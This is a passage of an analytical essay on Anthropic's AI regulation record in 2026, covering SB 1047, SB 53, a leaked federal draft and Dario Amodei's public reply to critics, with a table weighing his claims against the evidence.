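Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public for part of this period. It had announced a confidential draft of its registration statement for the sale and a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI ahead of the sale and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan (2026), *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*.

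Investors might like warnings that make Anthropic's models sound powerful, or rules that its rivals would find harder to follow. They would be less pleased if an evaluator reported that a profitable model had weak safeguards, or if a court ordered the model off the market. The stock rose sharply on the day of Amodei's November essay on federal rules, but one day's trading isn't enough to explain the rise. His financial interest is a reason to look closely at the terms he proposes, such as who pays evaluators, but it doesn't show whether the terms are good.

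### Amodei's reply to the charge that Anthropic weakens bills

The third common charge is that Anthropic praises bills and then weakens them. The best evidence is its SB 1047 letter, in which Anthropic asked California to remove most enforcement before harm occurs. Anthropic's 2025 public proposal was also among the two with the lightest requirements of the nine state, international and industry frameworks that CSIS compared. CSIS was surprised to find that it was the only one without security measures such as protection for model weights.

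Around 6 December 2026, Amodei replied in a long post on X to an advocate of strong AI rules who had argued that Anthropic's actions did not match its words. 凤凰网's full translation of the post does not name the advocate. Amodei said Anthropic's actions did match its words, and that people outside the company had often misunderstood the politics.

By his account, SB 1047 would almost certainly have been vetoed unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and Anthropic was still too small to count. The large companies hated the bill far more than most legislation. He spent several weeks reading it for hours a day, talking to other companies about their concerns, and drafting alternatives, and then wrote much of the letter of proposed amendments. Anthropic tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition and, he thinks, nearly succeeded. He also called Newsom to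 repeat the company's cautious support. An investor, he said, made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

Newsom vetoed even the amended bill, which fits this account, although he gave other reasons in his veto message. But in its July letter, Anthropic argued that pre-harm enforcement was bad policy because officials might enforce the wrong measures. It did not present its main request as a concession to win over other companies. Anthropic may also have believed the concession was politically necessary, but that alone does not explain what it asked for.

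Amodei went on to blame some safety advocates for pushing a bill that was too strong and too polarising, which he thinks helped create the anti-regulation coalition of 2025 and 2026. His claim is hard to test because companies and investors were already fighting SB 1047 and might have organised against a milder bill too.

On SB 53, he said that Anthropic had written an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the bill's sources, and that the bill's authors then had to compromise so that at least one other large company would be neutral. If this is right, critics are wrong to blame Anthropic for the weak result. He did not say whether the stronger draft required outside audits, a requirement that legislators removed from the bill that summer. He also said that SB 53 had made it possible to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

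On the leaked federal draft, he said that congressional offices had asked to see the June framework in legislative language and that he had told his staff to go ahead. He considered the text one part of a long process, not even a first draft of a complete law. He took responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked like a finished bill, and its preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

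Anthropic sounded more committed in October. Its spokesperson told *Politico* that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny. Cimino's explanation that month was closer to Amodei's. Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that the company was still working out whether it could turn newer ideas from Amodei's September essay into policy language.

Amodei's statement that Anthropic had advocated exactly the same things everywhere as in its published proposals is too strong. The draft departed from the June framework by requiring an imminent risk and by setting no standards for evaluators. Amodei had not read the draft, so he could not have checked it for such differences.

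| Amodei's claim | Evidence for it | What is unproven or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 needed a large company to be neutral | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it | Whether their opposition decided the veto |
| Anthropic tried to save SB 1047 | Two letters and the amendments legislators adopted | His talks with companies, the call to Newsom and the investor's threats |
| Anthropic wrote a stronger draft of SB 53 | Wiener's staff confirmed that it gave technical assistance | What the draft contained |
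| Anthropic played a key part in passing Illinois's law | Its public endorsement | How much difference it made, and whether it sought amendments |
| Anthropic was the first large AI company to support tests and audits that could block a model | Its June 2026 framework | OpenAI had called for licensing frontier models in 2023, and a regulator can refuse a licence |
| The leaked draft was a quick, partial effort | Cimino's explanation in October | The spokesperson's statement that Congress should act on it |

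Amodei wrote that an agency with unlimited power to approve or block models does not have to follow a rigorous process, and may therefore approve them too easily. An agency that has to justify its decisions, for example to a court, is often stricter in practice, so a bill that sounds weaker might protect the public better.

He gave no example, but the argument plausibly supports making officials give reasons. It does not justify everything in Anthropic's draft. A law could make the Commerce Department explain its decision to a judge without requiring proof that a catastrophe was imminent. Requiring reasons would also do little about overly lenient approvals if the agency had to give them only when it blocked a model.

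Amodei promised that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators and the rest of his November outline. He also promised that it would endorse state and federal bills or propose amendments, depending on how well they fitted the outline. He was not sure that Anthropic would write legislative text again, and thought an informal framework that members of Congress could borrow from might work better. Outsiders could compare the leaked draft with Anthropic's public promises clause by clause, but that will be much harder if the company makes its requests in conversation.
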